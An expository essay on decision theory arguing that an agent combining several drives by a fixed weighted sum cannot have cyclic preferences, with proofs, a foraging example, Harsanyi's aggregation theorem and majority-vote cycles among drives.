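# Why a weighted sum of several drives never produces preference cycles

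## Drives, preferences and cycles

An agent has a preference cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists have studied cycles since at least the 1950s, when psychologists looked for them in the laboratory and philosophers asked whether a rational person could have them. People and animals, and perhaps some trained computer systems, have more than one *drive*, meaning an internal source of evaluation that ranks or scores options on its own terms. Hunger and fear are both drives, and they often disagree. Whether such disagreement leads to cycles depends on how the agent combines its drives. If it adds up their scores with fixed weights, its preferences never form a cycle.

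### Preference, transitivity and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference belongs to an agent and compares one option with another, unlike the judgement that a single thing is good. An agent strictly prefers A to B when it ranks A above B, and is indifferent when it ranks them equally. It weakly prefers A to B in both cases, since it ranks A at least as high as B. An agent that strictly prefers A to B does not also strictly prefer B to A.

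An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Economists commonly assume completeness, but people don't need it in everyday life. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. A person may also be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from thinking the two losses equally bad.

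*Transitivity* is the condition that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers A to C. The condition can also apply to weak preference and to indifference, where it is easier to break. An old example uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, but her strict preferences contain no cycle, because whenever she prefers one cup to another, it has less sugar.

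A cycle of strict preferences always breaks transitivity. The converse holds only if the agent has a strict preference between every two options. If such an agent prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, it must prefer C to A, which completes a cycle. Checking its options three at a time is also enough to detect any cycle. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, it must also prefer either C to A, which makes a cycle of A, B and C, or A to C, which makes a cycle of A, C and D. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

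A *utility function* assigns each option a number so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. An agent with a preference cycle has no utility function, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. Tversky (1969) noted in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that transitivity is necessary for a utility function, and that it is also sufficient if the agent can compare any two options and the options are finite or countable in number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if an agent prefers A to B to C, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 5, −2 both represent its preferences.

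The standard reason for thinking a cycle irrational is the *money pump*. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that will pay a little for each swap to something it prefers, can trade A for C, C for B and B for A, ending up with its original option and less money. Paying for what one could have kept for free looks irrational, whatever the options are. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version of the argument in 1955, and it has needed repair since. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds the standard version unconvincing because an agent that knows all the offers in advance can decline a trade. He builds other versions that he thinks work even against an agent with foresight. The argument also requires that the agent pay for each preferred swap, however many swaps it has already made.

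Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, and the same person faced with the same two options may take one today and the other tomorrow. Tversky therefore gave preference a probabilistic reading. Let P(x,y) be the probability that the agent picks x when the choice is between x and y. The agent prefers x to y if it picks x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes *weak stochastic transitivity*:

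If P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½, then P(x,z) ≥ ½.

Suppose an agent faces each pair twenty times and picks A over B fourteen times, B over C thirteen times, and C over A twelve times. Each of the three tallies is a mixture, but the majorities run in a circle, and if the underlying probabilities match the tallies, the agent violates weak stochastic transitivity. (Twelve out of twenty could easily be luck, which is why experimenters need many repetitions.)

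Tversky held that inconsistency alone could not produce violations of weak stochastic transitivity. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter and colleagues (2011) dispute what follows from these violations. They argue that an agent can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having had an intransitive preference, because it might follow different transitive rankings on different occasions, and the tallies would mix them. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, raise the same possibility about Tversky's own data. A cycle in majority choices is therefore weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than it looks, and anyone who reports a cycle needs to say whether it lies in the agent's preferences at one time or in choice frequencies added up over many occasions.

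### Shards

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is an account of where an agent's drives come from. It concerns reinforcement learners, which are systems that act, receive a reward signal after some of their actions, and change so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely to happen again. Pope and Turner apply the idea to the human brain, and they think it may hold for artificial neural networks trained in a similar way. On their view, a person's values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", in the words of *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher. Each such influence is a *shard*. In the summary's example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the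 decision to spend time together or to tell a joke. Over time this forms a friendship shard, which inclines the person towards the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the programme, traces the process from infancy. A baby's first movements are more or less random. Eventually a lollipop reaches its tongue, and the sugar activates innate reward circuitry. That circuitry is too crude to single out the computations that brought the lollipop closer, so it strengthens roughly everything that was newly active just before. Useful computations keep leading to reward and grow stronger, while random twitches that happened to coincide with the first lollipop do not. Soon the sight of a bright red disk triggers reaching. Reaching then links up with other strengthened computations, such as crying until an adult brings the lollipop within range, and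 a full-sized shard is a chain of many such computations.

Two features of this account matter for cycles. A shard is active only in some contexts, so its influence on a choice may vary between situations. A small shard also need not evaluate anything. Udell describes the simplest ones as circuits that detect a trigger and run a fixed sequence of movements. Such a circuit is not yet a drive, since it neither ranks nor scores options. Only larger shards, which respond to many situations and can tell better outcomes from worse ones, come close to being drives, and Udell treats each of these as one term in a utility function.

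The theory is speculative, and Udell writes that it is "probably not going to pan out". A later essay, *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, compares it with research on the brain and finds that it fits fairly well with conditioning, the kind of learning that Pavlov studied in dogs. The essay's main objection is that shard theory leaves out top-down control. Someone on a diet may want juice but drink water instead because of a conscious plan. Whether human values are shards remains unsettled, but the dieter, like the baby, makes a single choice under several influences.

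### From several drives to cycles

An agent that chooses by a weighted sum of several drives never has cyclic preferences, so finding no cycles in its choices doesn't show that it has a single goal. Someone might draw that conclusion because they expect competing drives to produce cycles. If one drive decides between A and B, another between B and C, and a third between C and A, the agent could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

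Everyday experience lends this some support. Udell mentions people who swing between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar, and explains the swings as one shard taking over whenever something brings alcohol to mind. In a related argument, Walasek and Brown (2023) reject the common assumption that the mind converts all options into one currency of value. They propose that people can compare two things only with respect to some particular value, which may reflect a goal or a current state and may change from case to case. If there is no universal scale, they argue, Arrow's impossibility theorem severely limits how rational an individual's decisions can be. The theorem, which comes from the study of voting, states that no method of merging several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.

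Walasek and Brown derive inconsistency from the lack of a common scale. An agent can have many drives and still have a common scale, so having several drives does not by itself imply preference cycles.

Any complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options have a utility function, whatever process inside the agent produced them. The function assigns each option one number, and it is easy to misread that number as the measure of a single goal. The numbers show how the agent ranks its options, not how many drives contributed to the ranking.

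The claim that several drives must lead to cycles is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, that an agent without cycles has only one drive. A single agent with several drives and no cycles would refute both.

### Three drives and three options

Suppose an animal with drives for food, safety and novelty has to choose among three places to forage, A, B and C. Each drive gives each place a number, called a *component utility*, which is higher the better the place satisfies that drive. Each drive also has a *fixed weight*, a multiplier that stays the same for every option, pair of options and occasion.

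| Option | Food (weight 0.4) | Safety (weight 0.35) | Novelty (weight 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The food drive ranks the places A, B, C; the safety drive ranks them B, C, A; and the novelty drive ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but together they conflict about as much as three rankings can. Each place comes first in one ranking and last in another, and no two places appear in the same order in all three.

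The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order because the animal will add them, whereas only the order matters in a utility function. Doubling all the food scores would leave the food ranking unchanged, but it would have the same effect as doubling the weight on food and could change which place the animal chooses. The example assumes that the scores for different drives share a common scale, which Walasek and Brown doubt people have.

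With the table in hand, the animal could go about its choice in two quite different ways, which Tversky called "horizontal" and "vertical". On the horizontal method it takes one place at a time and works out an *option score*, a single number that does not depend on what the place is up against. The simplest option score is the *weighted sum*, each component utility times its weight, all added together:

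A: 0.4 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.05

B: 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.10

The animal narrowly prefers B. It could have computed A's score of 2.05 before it knew that B existed, and the score would be the same if the alternative were C.

In the vertical method, the animal compares the two places one drive at a time. A is better than B by one point on food, worse by two on safety and better by one on novelty. If the animal combines these results by counting the drives that favor each place, A wins two to one. The drives and scores are the same as before, but the choice is reversed. A *pairwise-comparative rule* like this one never gives A an overall score of its own, only a result against B.

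Tversky thought that the way options are presented affects how people choose between them. If each candidate in an election appears separately and gives their views on every issue, voters will tend to form an overall impression of each candidate and compare the impressions. If all the candidates speak on one issue at a time, voters will tend to compare them on each issue and add up the results. He also thought this second, vertical method was generally easier. It is simpler to judge how far two job applicants differ in intelligence than to judge the combined value of one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability, because the first judgement uses only one set of units.

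Birnbaum and colleagues write that if each option "creates an independent subjective value" and people choose by comparing those values, their choices will be transitive apart from error. If people compare features of the options instead, their choices might violate transitivity, but they don't have to. Suppose the animal compares A with B drive by drive and multiplies each difference by the drive's weight before adding: 0.4 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = −0.05. This is the same as the difference between the total scores, 2.05 for A and 2.10 for B, so B wins again. Whether an agent's preferences can cycle depends on whether its choice between every pair agrees with some score that each option has on its own, not on the order in which the agent does the arithmetic.

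## Why a fixed weighted sum cannot produce a cycle

The foraging animal's total is 2.05 for A, 2.10 for B, and 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85 for C. The animal therefore prefers B to A, A to C, and B to C, so its preferences contain no cycle even though its drives conflict.

The same is true of every weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose an agent has n drives. Let uᵢ(x) be the component utility that drive i assigns to option x, and let wᵢ be the fixed weight on that drive. The agent's total for x is

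U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

and the agent prefers x to y exactly when U(x) is greater than U(y). Two short proofs show that such an agent never has a cycle.

### Two proofs

The first proof uses only the order of the real numbers. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Then U(A) > U(B) and U(B) > U(C), so U(A) > U(C), and the agent prefers A to C. It cannot also prefer C to A, because U(C) would have to exceed U(A). Similarly, if the agent prefers each option in a longer chain to the one after it, the totals fall at every step, so the last option has a lower total than the first. The same argument with "at least as great as" in place of "greater than" shows that weak preference is transitive, and with "equal to" it shows that indifference is transitive.

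Tversky gave this argument for what he called the additive model. He wrote the model without weights, but it still covers weighted sums, because multiplying a component utility by its weight gives another component utility.

The second proof looks at the margins between options. Go round the loop from A to B to C and back to A, and add up the three differences:

[U(A) − U(B)] + [U(B) − U(C)] + [U(C) − U(A)] = 0.

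When the three differences are added, each total appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. A cycle would need all three differences to be positive, and three positive numbers cannot add to zero. In the example the differences are −0.05, +0.25 and −0.20. The same cancellation occurs in a loop of any length.

This proof also shows what happens to the conflict between the drives. The table splits each difference into the weighted contributions from food, safety and novelty.

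| Drive | A minus B | B minus C | C minus A | Sum round the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Safety | −0.70 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Novelty | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Total | −0.05 | +0.25 | −0.20 | 0 |

Each drive favors two steps of the loop and opposes the third, and its opposition to that step is exactly as large as its support for the other two combined. The weighted sum avoids a cycle because it keeps the sizes of these differences. Two of the three drives favor each step, so an animal that only counted how many drives favored each place would ignore those sizes and choose in a cycle.

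The zero sum also explains why a money pump fails against this animal. If the animal could pay for swaps in units of its own total, it would pay up to 0.05 to move from A to B and up to 0.20 to move from C to A. But it would demand at least 0.25 to move from B to C, which is the most a trader could collect from the other two swaps.

### What can change without creating a cycle

Neither proof depends on the number of drives, since an agent with three thousand drives has one total for each option, just as an agent with three does. The proofs also don't require the drives to agree about anything.

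The weights need not be positive. Suppose the animal has eaten far too much and now avoids food, so that the weight on food is −0.4. The totals become −0.35 for A, 0.50 for B and 1.05 for C, and the animal ranks the places C, B, A. Its preferences have changed a great deal, but they still form a ranking. (The weight then has to stay at −0.4 for all its comparisons.)

The component utilities need not share a meaningful scale for preferences to be transitive. If Walasek and Brown are right, there may be no correct number of points of safety to trade for one point of food, so the animal's weights would be arbitrary. Its preferences would still be transitive if it used the same weights every time. The lack of a common scale can lead to cycles only if it makes the animal compare different pairs in different ways, which Walasek and Brown think people do.

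Tversky pointed out that his proof "does not depend on the additivity assumption" and covers any model that assigns each option one value and chooses according to those values. An agent could multiply its component utilities, or take the smallest of them, and it would still have one number per option. In the foraging example, both of these rules give a three-way tie, because every place has a product of 6 and a minimum of 1. If the animal applies the weights before taking the minimum, A gets 0.35, B gets 0.25 and C gets 0.40, so it ranks the places C, A, B, whereas the weighted sum ranked them B, A, C. Changing the formula can change the ranking, but no formula that gives each option one value can create a cycle.

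Drives may also interact. An animal might value food only in places above some level of safety. No weighted sum of separate food and safety scores describes this animal, but it still has an option score, so its preferences contain no cycles. Cumulative prospect theory, an influential account of how people judge gambles, distorts probabilities and treats losses differently from gains, but it too assigns each gamble a single number. It cannot predict a cycle whatever its parameter values, so a real and repeatable cycle in someone's preferences would count against the theory as a whole.

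### One score, the same in every comparison

The proofs assume that the animal uses the same number for A when it compares A with B as when it compares C with A. In the second proof, U(A) cancels only because it has the same value both times it appears.

An agent can break this condition without changing its drives, component utilities or weights. Suppose the animal wants to put its three drives on an equal footing before adding them up. Whenever it compares two places, it rescales each drive's scores so that the better place gets 1 and the worse gets 0, then applies the usual weights. When it compares A and B, A gets 0.4 for food and 0.25 for novelty, or 0.65 in all, and B gets 0.35 for safety, so it prefers A. Between B and C, B gets 0.75 and C gets 0.25, so it prefers B. Between C and A, C gets 0.60 and A gets 0.40, so it prefers C, which completes a cycle.

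The animal calculated a weighted sum with the same weights each time, but A scored 0.65 in one comparison and 0.40 in the other because its rescaled scores depended on which place it was compared with. The three winning margins are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which add to 1 instead of 0. If the animal had rescaled once, over all three places, each drive would have given its places 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals would have been 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C, again giving the order B, A, C.

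Fixed weights rule out cycles only if the component utilities are also fixed. If the weights change from one comparison to the next, cycles can occur even when every component utility stays the same.

### Uncertain outcomes

Agents often choose between options without knowing how they will turn out. Economists use the word *prospect* for an option that gives each possible outcome some probability, and they commonly score a prospect by its *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results. If p(x) is the probability of outcome x, then

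expected total = Σₓ p(x)U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x)].

On the left, the agent computes its total for each outcome, then averages over the outcomes. On the right, it averages each drive's component utilities over the outcomes, then takes the weighted sum of those averages. The two are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter.

Suppose a path leads to A or C with equal probability. Averaging the totals for A and C gives (2.05 + 1.85) / 2 = 1.95. Weighting the path's expected scores of 2 on food, 1.5 on safety and 2.5 on novelty gives the same result: 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.95. The animal can compare this number with the number for any other path or place, so its preferences among uncertain options have no cycles either.

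This is still true if the drives use different probabilities. Suppose the safety drive uses an 80 percent chance that the path leads to A, the most dangerous place, while the other two drives still use 50 percent. The path's safety score falls to 1.2 and its total to 1.845, just below C's 1.85. The animal now prefers going straight to C over taking a path that leads to either C or A, although it likes A better than C. This is a bad choice, and the animal no longer maximizes the expected value of any single total, but the preference isn't part of a cycle because the path scores 1.845 in every comparison.

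### A threshold on the total

So far the animal prefers B to A because B's total is 0.05 higher, but a real animal might not notice so small a difference. Psychologists call the smallest detectable difference the *just-noticeable difference*. *Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market*, an economics seminar paper, treats the standard model of choice as an idealization that sets this difference to zero.

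Suppose the agent prefers x to y only if U(x) > U(y) + δ, where the threshold δ is positive, and is indifferent if neither total exceeds the other by more than δ. With δ = 0.22, the animal is indifferent between B and A, which differ by 0.05, and between A and C, which differ by 0.20. But it prefers B to C, which differ by 0.25. Its indifference is not transitive because two differences below the threshold can add up to one above it. Similarly, a coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar can taste the difference many grains make.

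Strict preference remains transitive. If the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then U(x) exceeds U(y) by more than δ and U(y) exceeds U(z) by more than δ, so U(x) exceeds U(z) by more than 2δ. The second proof also works here, because a cycle would need three differences that are each greater than δ and add to zero.

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, was the first to work this out in general. He dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive and described a class of preferences, *semiorders*, that is "substantially equivalent" to a utility theory with just-noticeable differences. His threshold may depend on the level of utility, so an agent could be more sensitive to small differences between poor options than between good ones. Strict preference is still transitive.

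Two years later Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved a theorem for the case of a constant threshold δ. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, states it for an agent with preferences over a finite set of options. The theorem has three conditions. First, the agent never prefers an option to itself. Second, whenever it prefers w to x and y to z, it also prefers w to z or y to x. Third, whenever it prefers w to x and x to y, then for every option z it prefers w to z or z to y. These conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function u for which the agent prefers x to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. The first and third conditions imply transitivity. If the agent prefers w to x and x to y, letting z be w in the third condition means that it prefers w to w or w to y. It cannot prefer w to itself, so it must prefer w to y.

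Preferences still contain no cycle if the threshold varies from pair to pair. Suppose the animal needs a difference of 0.30 between totals to tell B from C, perhaps because they look alike, but only 0.04 to tell apart any other two places. It prefers B to A and A to C, but is indifferent between B and C, so its strict preferences are not transitive. A cycle would require it to prefer a place with a lower total to one with a higher total at some point, and it never does. This argument does not cover a threshold on the differences within a single drive, which can reverse the direction of a choice.

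### Harsanyi's theorem

Products, minimums and sums all avoid cycles, so the absence of cycles is no reason to expect a sum in particular. The best-known argument for a sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was interested in societies and not in drives. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how the good of a society depends on the good of its members. His answer, now known as the aggregation theorem, was that under a few conditions it is a weighted sum of their utilities. The mathematics is the same if drives take the place of the members and the whole agent takes the place of the society. The premises then become:

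1. The agent's preferences over prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each drive's ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
3. If every drive ranks one prospect at least as high as another, so does the agent, and if some drive also ranks it strictly higher, so does the agent. Economists call this condition *ex ante Pareto*.

The version in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) has four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are familiar. Independence requires that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when the same chance of a third prospect is added to both. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them could not be outweighed.

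Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem using two people and some fruit, but the proof is also easy to follow with two drives, food and safety. Each drive's scores run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. The scores reflect attitudes to risk, so an outcome has a food score of 0.6 if the food drive is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the drive's best outcome and a 40 percent chance of its worst. The whole agent's preferences have scores of the same kind, with 1 for the outcome that is best for both drives and 0 for the one that is worst for both. The notation (a, s) stands for an outcome with a food score of a and a safety score of s.

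One prospect gives an even chance of (a, s) or (0, 0), so the drives do well or badly together. Another gives an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, s), so exactly one drive does well. In both prospects, the food drive has an even chance of a or 0, and the safety drive has an even chance of s or 0. Each drive is therefore indifferent between the prospects, so by the third premise the agent is too.

Next we need the agent's score for (a, 0). Let w be its score for (1, 0), the outcome that is best for food and worst for safety. The food drive is indifferent between a for certain and a probability a of 1, and the safety drive gets 0 in either case. The agent must therefore be indifferent between (a, 0) and a probability a of (1, 0), with (0, 0) otherwise, so its score for (a, 0) is a × w. In the same way, if its score for (0, 1) is v, its score for (0, s) is s × v.

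The first prospect has an expected score of half of U(a, s), and the second has an expected score of half of (aw + sv). The agent is indifferent between them, so

U(a, s) = w × a + v × s,

which is a weighted sum with one fixed weight for each drive. Harsanyi's own version in 1955 used a weaker third premise, which requires the agent to be indifferent only where every drive is. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, the weights in that version need not be positive.

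An animal that uses the minimum has to violate one of the premises. Suppose the scores are expected-utility scores and a fourth place, D, scores 2 on every drive. A prospect with an equal chance of A, B or C also gives each drive an expected score of 2, so every drive is indifferent between the prospect and D. If the animal takes the minimum for each place and then averages, the prospect gets 1 and D gets 2, so the animal prefers D although no drive does, which violates the third premise. If it averages first and then takes the minimum, the prospect gets 2, but A, B and C get only 1 each. The animal is then indifferent among the three places but prefers a random draw from them to any one of them, which violates independence.

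That last preference is defensible, because a random draw gives every drive a chance, and someone might value that for its own sake. Peter Diamond objected to independence for societies in 1967, and Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that critics have doubted in particular whether the axiom should apply to the overall ranking. She also reports an objection to the third premise by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people are sovereign about their tastes but that their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. The objection seems at least as strong for drives. If the safety drive overestimates the danger of a path, the agent has little reason to follow a unanimous preference that rests on that mistake.

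The proof also assumes that outcomes for different drives combine freely, so that there is an outcome that is best for food and worst for safety. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless in ethics, where one can consider any logically possible situation. An animal with only three places to forage has fewer combinations, so the assumption may not hold for it. Harsanyi's original version of the theorem holds without the assumption, but the weights are then no longer unique.

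Transitivity is one of the axioms in the first premise, so Harsanyi's theorem applies only to agents that have no cycles to begin with. It therefore can't show that an agent with several drives has no cycles. It does give a reason to think that an agent without cycles behaves as if it were adding up its drives, provided it also handles risk in the orthodox way and respects agreement among its drives.

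The main objection concerns the words "as if". Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out that the utilities in the theorem come from rankings of risky prospects, and that nothing in the theorem connects them with how well off anyone is. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none have about 3.2. Harsanyi's sum favors the equal outcome, although total well-being is ten in both. On this view, Harsanyi proved that a sum of utilities can represent the overall ranking, whereas utilitarianism is a claim about the sum of well-being.

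For drives, the corresponding worry is that the numbers in the theorem may not measure how strong a drive is. A food drive might have a physical intensity, such as the firing rate of some group of neurons, and its utility might rise only with the square root of that intensity. The agent would then satisfy all three premises without adding intensities. When outcomes are certain, it would not even need to add utilities, because multiplying the exponentials of the weighted utilities gives the same ranking as adding the weighted utilities.

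Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" did not pick out a precise quantity before decision theory. Harsanyi therefore had no independent quantity to confuse with utility, and he was free to propose a precise meaning for the word. This defense is weaker for drives than for well-being, because a firing rate is a definite quantity with or without a theory of choice. We can therefore ask whether the agent adds those rates, and it may not.

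In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start from an independent ranking of riskless outcomes by the sum of individual utilities, and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted variant of that sum. Applied to drives, their result would help someone who already had an independent measure of each drive and a reason to rank outcomes by adding those measures. Few people studying animals or neural networks have both.

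Another gap matters more for cycles. Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of rankings, one for each drive and one for the agent, and gives weights for that set. If the food drive ranks prospects differently after a meal, the theorem must be applied again and may give different weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, studies a multi-profile version, which covers many possible sets of individual utilities together. Someone would need a version of that sort to argue that the weights should stay the same when the drives change.

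## Majority and unanimity among drives

A weighted sum needs a number from every drive for every option, but some drives may only rank the options, without measuring how much better one is than another. The agent then has no numbers to add, and the obvious substitute is a weighted vote. For each pair of options, each drive's weight goes to the option it ranks higher, and the agent prefers the option with more total weight.

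### The foraging table as an election

In the foraging example, the vote gives the same tallies as rescaling the scores for each pair did, because rescaling two scores to 1 and 0 keeps only their order. A beats B 0.65 to 0.35, B beats C 0.75 to 0.25, and C beats A 0.60 to 0.40, which completes a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that elections can produce such a cycle, which political scientists call a *Condorcet cycle* or the voters' paradox.

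The winning margins around the loop add up to 1, not to 0 as in a weighted sum, where safety's opposition to one step canceled its support for the other two. In the vote, safety counts for 0.35 at each step, however much the options differ in safety. It supports two steps and opposes one, so it adds a net 0.35 to the total. If wolves moved into A and its safety score fell to −1,000, A would still beat B by 0.65 to 0.35.

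With three options, a drive that has no ties ranks them in one of six ways. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are *forward*, because each agrees with two of the three steps "A over B, B over C, C over A". The other three, ACB, CBA and BAC, are *backward* and agree with only one. When the margins around the loop are added up, each forward drive therefore adds its weight to the sum and each backward drive subtracts its weight. In the foraging example all three drives are forward, so the sum is their total weight.

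The vote is still related to the weighted sum. Each margin splits into two parts:

| Step | Margin in the vote | Part that cancels | Part that pushes round the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 0.50 | +0.17 | 0.33 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |

The canceling part is exactly two thirds of the difference between the animal's weighted-sum totals, because the scores in the example are evenly spaced. Alone, it would rank the places B, A, C. The other part is the same at every step, and a cycle occurs when it is large enough to make all three margins positive. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox*, uses algebra of this kind to study patterns of pairwise majorities. He finds the foundations of this algebra in homology theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with loops and boundaries.

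### How many drives a majority cycle needs

A single drive cannot produce a cycle, because its ranking is transitive. Two drives of equal weight cannot produce one by majority either. If the agent prefers A to B by majority, neither drive ranks B above A, since that would leave at best a tie. So if the agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each drive would rank A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as A. A transitive ranking allows this only if all three are level, and then there would be no majority for any option over another.

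If the two weights differ, the heavier drive decides every pair in which it ranks one option above the other, and the lighter drive only breaks ties. This also produces a ranking, so a majority cycle needs at least three drives.

If one drive has more than half the total weight and never ranks two options equally, it wins every vote. The agent's preferences then copy that drive's ranking and contain no cycle, however many other drives there are. If the drive ranks three options equally, the other drives decide among those three, and their votes may still form a cycle.

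When none of the three drives has half the weight or more, any two outweigh the third, so the exact weights make no difference. The animal with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 chooses as it would with equal weights. If the weight on food rises to 0.55 and the others fall so that the total stays at 1, the animal adopts the food drive's ranking of A, B and C.

### May's marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that people hold such votes in their heads. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he asked 62 college students to choose among three imaginary marriage partners, x, y and z. From highest to lowest, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw them only in pairs, at different times, and could not declare a tie.

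Seventeen students, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May thought they did so because they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. He concluded that in many economic situations a utility function cannot represent people's preferences even approximately, and that economists should ask "Under what conditions does transitivity fail?"

The experiment supports a weaker claim than that. May arranged the criteria so that anyone who chose by counting them would cycle, and 45 of the 62 students did not. Even the 17 who did may not have been counting. Each may have ranked the partners by one favorite criterion and made a mistake on one choice, since a single mistake on the right pair turns any of the three rankings into May's cycle. But if every choice carried the same independent chance of a mistake, at most 4 in 27 students, or about nine of the 62, would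 be expected to show that cycle.

The result fits better if students picked one criterion at random for each pair. Such a student has a two-thirds chance of choosing the majority's partner in each pair, and so an 8 in 27 chance of producing May's cycle. This predicts about 18 students with May's cycle and about two with the reverse cycle. May found 17 with the first and none with the second, but with numbers this small, the lack of reverse cycles is only weak evidence against this explanation.

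Repeating each choice would help separate the explanations. A student who counts criteria should choose x over y nearly every time, while one who picks a criterion at random should do so about two times in three. *Transitive mate preferences*, by Wang, He and He, used a repeated design with pairs of potential partners for both short-term and long-term relationships, and its title suggests the opposite conclusion from May's. When May presented his result in Chicago in December 1952, the economist Andreas Papandreou reported an experiment at the same session that found no evidence against transitivity.

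### How often random rankings cycle

May chose his criteria to conflict in a circle. To see how often that would happen by chance, suppose three equally weighted drives each rank three options at random, with no ties. Each drive has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations.

In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each margin is at least one vote, so the three margins add up to at least 3. Each forward drive adds 1 to that sum and each backward drive subtracts 1, so all three drives must be forward and each margin must be exactly one vote. This requires each drive to hold a different one of the three forward rankings, which can happen in six ways. Another six combinations give the cycle in the opposite direction, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6 percent.

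With five drives the chance is about 6.9 percent, and it levels off as the number grows. For very many drives, the three margins behave like three normally distributed quantities. Any two of them have a correlation of −1/3, because a random ranking agrees with both or neither of two successive steps one time in three and splits them two times in three. The standard formula for three such quantities then gives

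chance of a cycle = 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

Even with a huge number of drives ranking three options at random, a majority cycle occurs less than one time in eleven. The chance of a cycle somewhere rises with the number of options. Thirty options can be split into ten separate groups of three, and with three random drives the chance that at least one of those groups cycles is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44 percent.

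Real drives do not rank things at random, so these figures are only a benchmark, but they matter for what an observer can infer from seeing no cycle. Drives that mostly agree will produce cycles less often than this, while drives that conflict in the rotating pattern of the foraging table will produce one every time.

### Options along a line

Some conflicts between drives never produce a majority cycle. Suppose an animal is choosing how far from a river to sleep. The food drive ranks 50 meters highest, the novelty drive 200 and the safety drive 500, and each drive ranks other distances lower the further they are from its peak in either direction. Economists call such rankings *single-peaked*.

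Let A, B and C be any three distances, in order of length. No drive ranks B last, because at least one of the other two lies beyond B from the drive's favorite distance. Suppose a majority ranks A above B. Those drives must all rank C last, so the same majority ranks A above C. A cycle from A to B to C and back to A would also need a majority for C over A, which is impossible. The reverse cycle fails for the same reason, since any majority that ranks C above B also ranks C above A.

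The winner is the favorite of the middle drive, counting by weight. Here, 200 meters beats any place nearer the river with at least 0.60 of the weight, from novelty and safety, and any place farther away with at least 0.65, from food and novelty.

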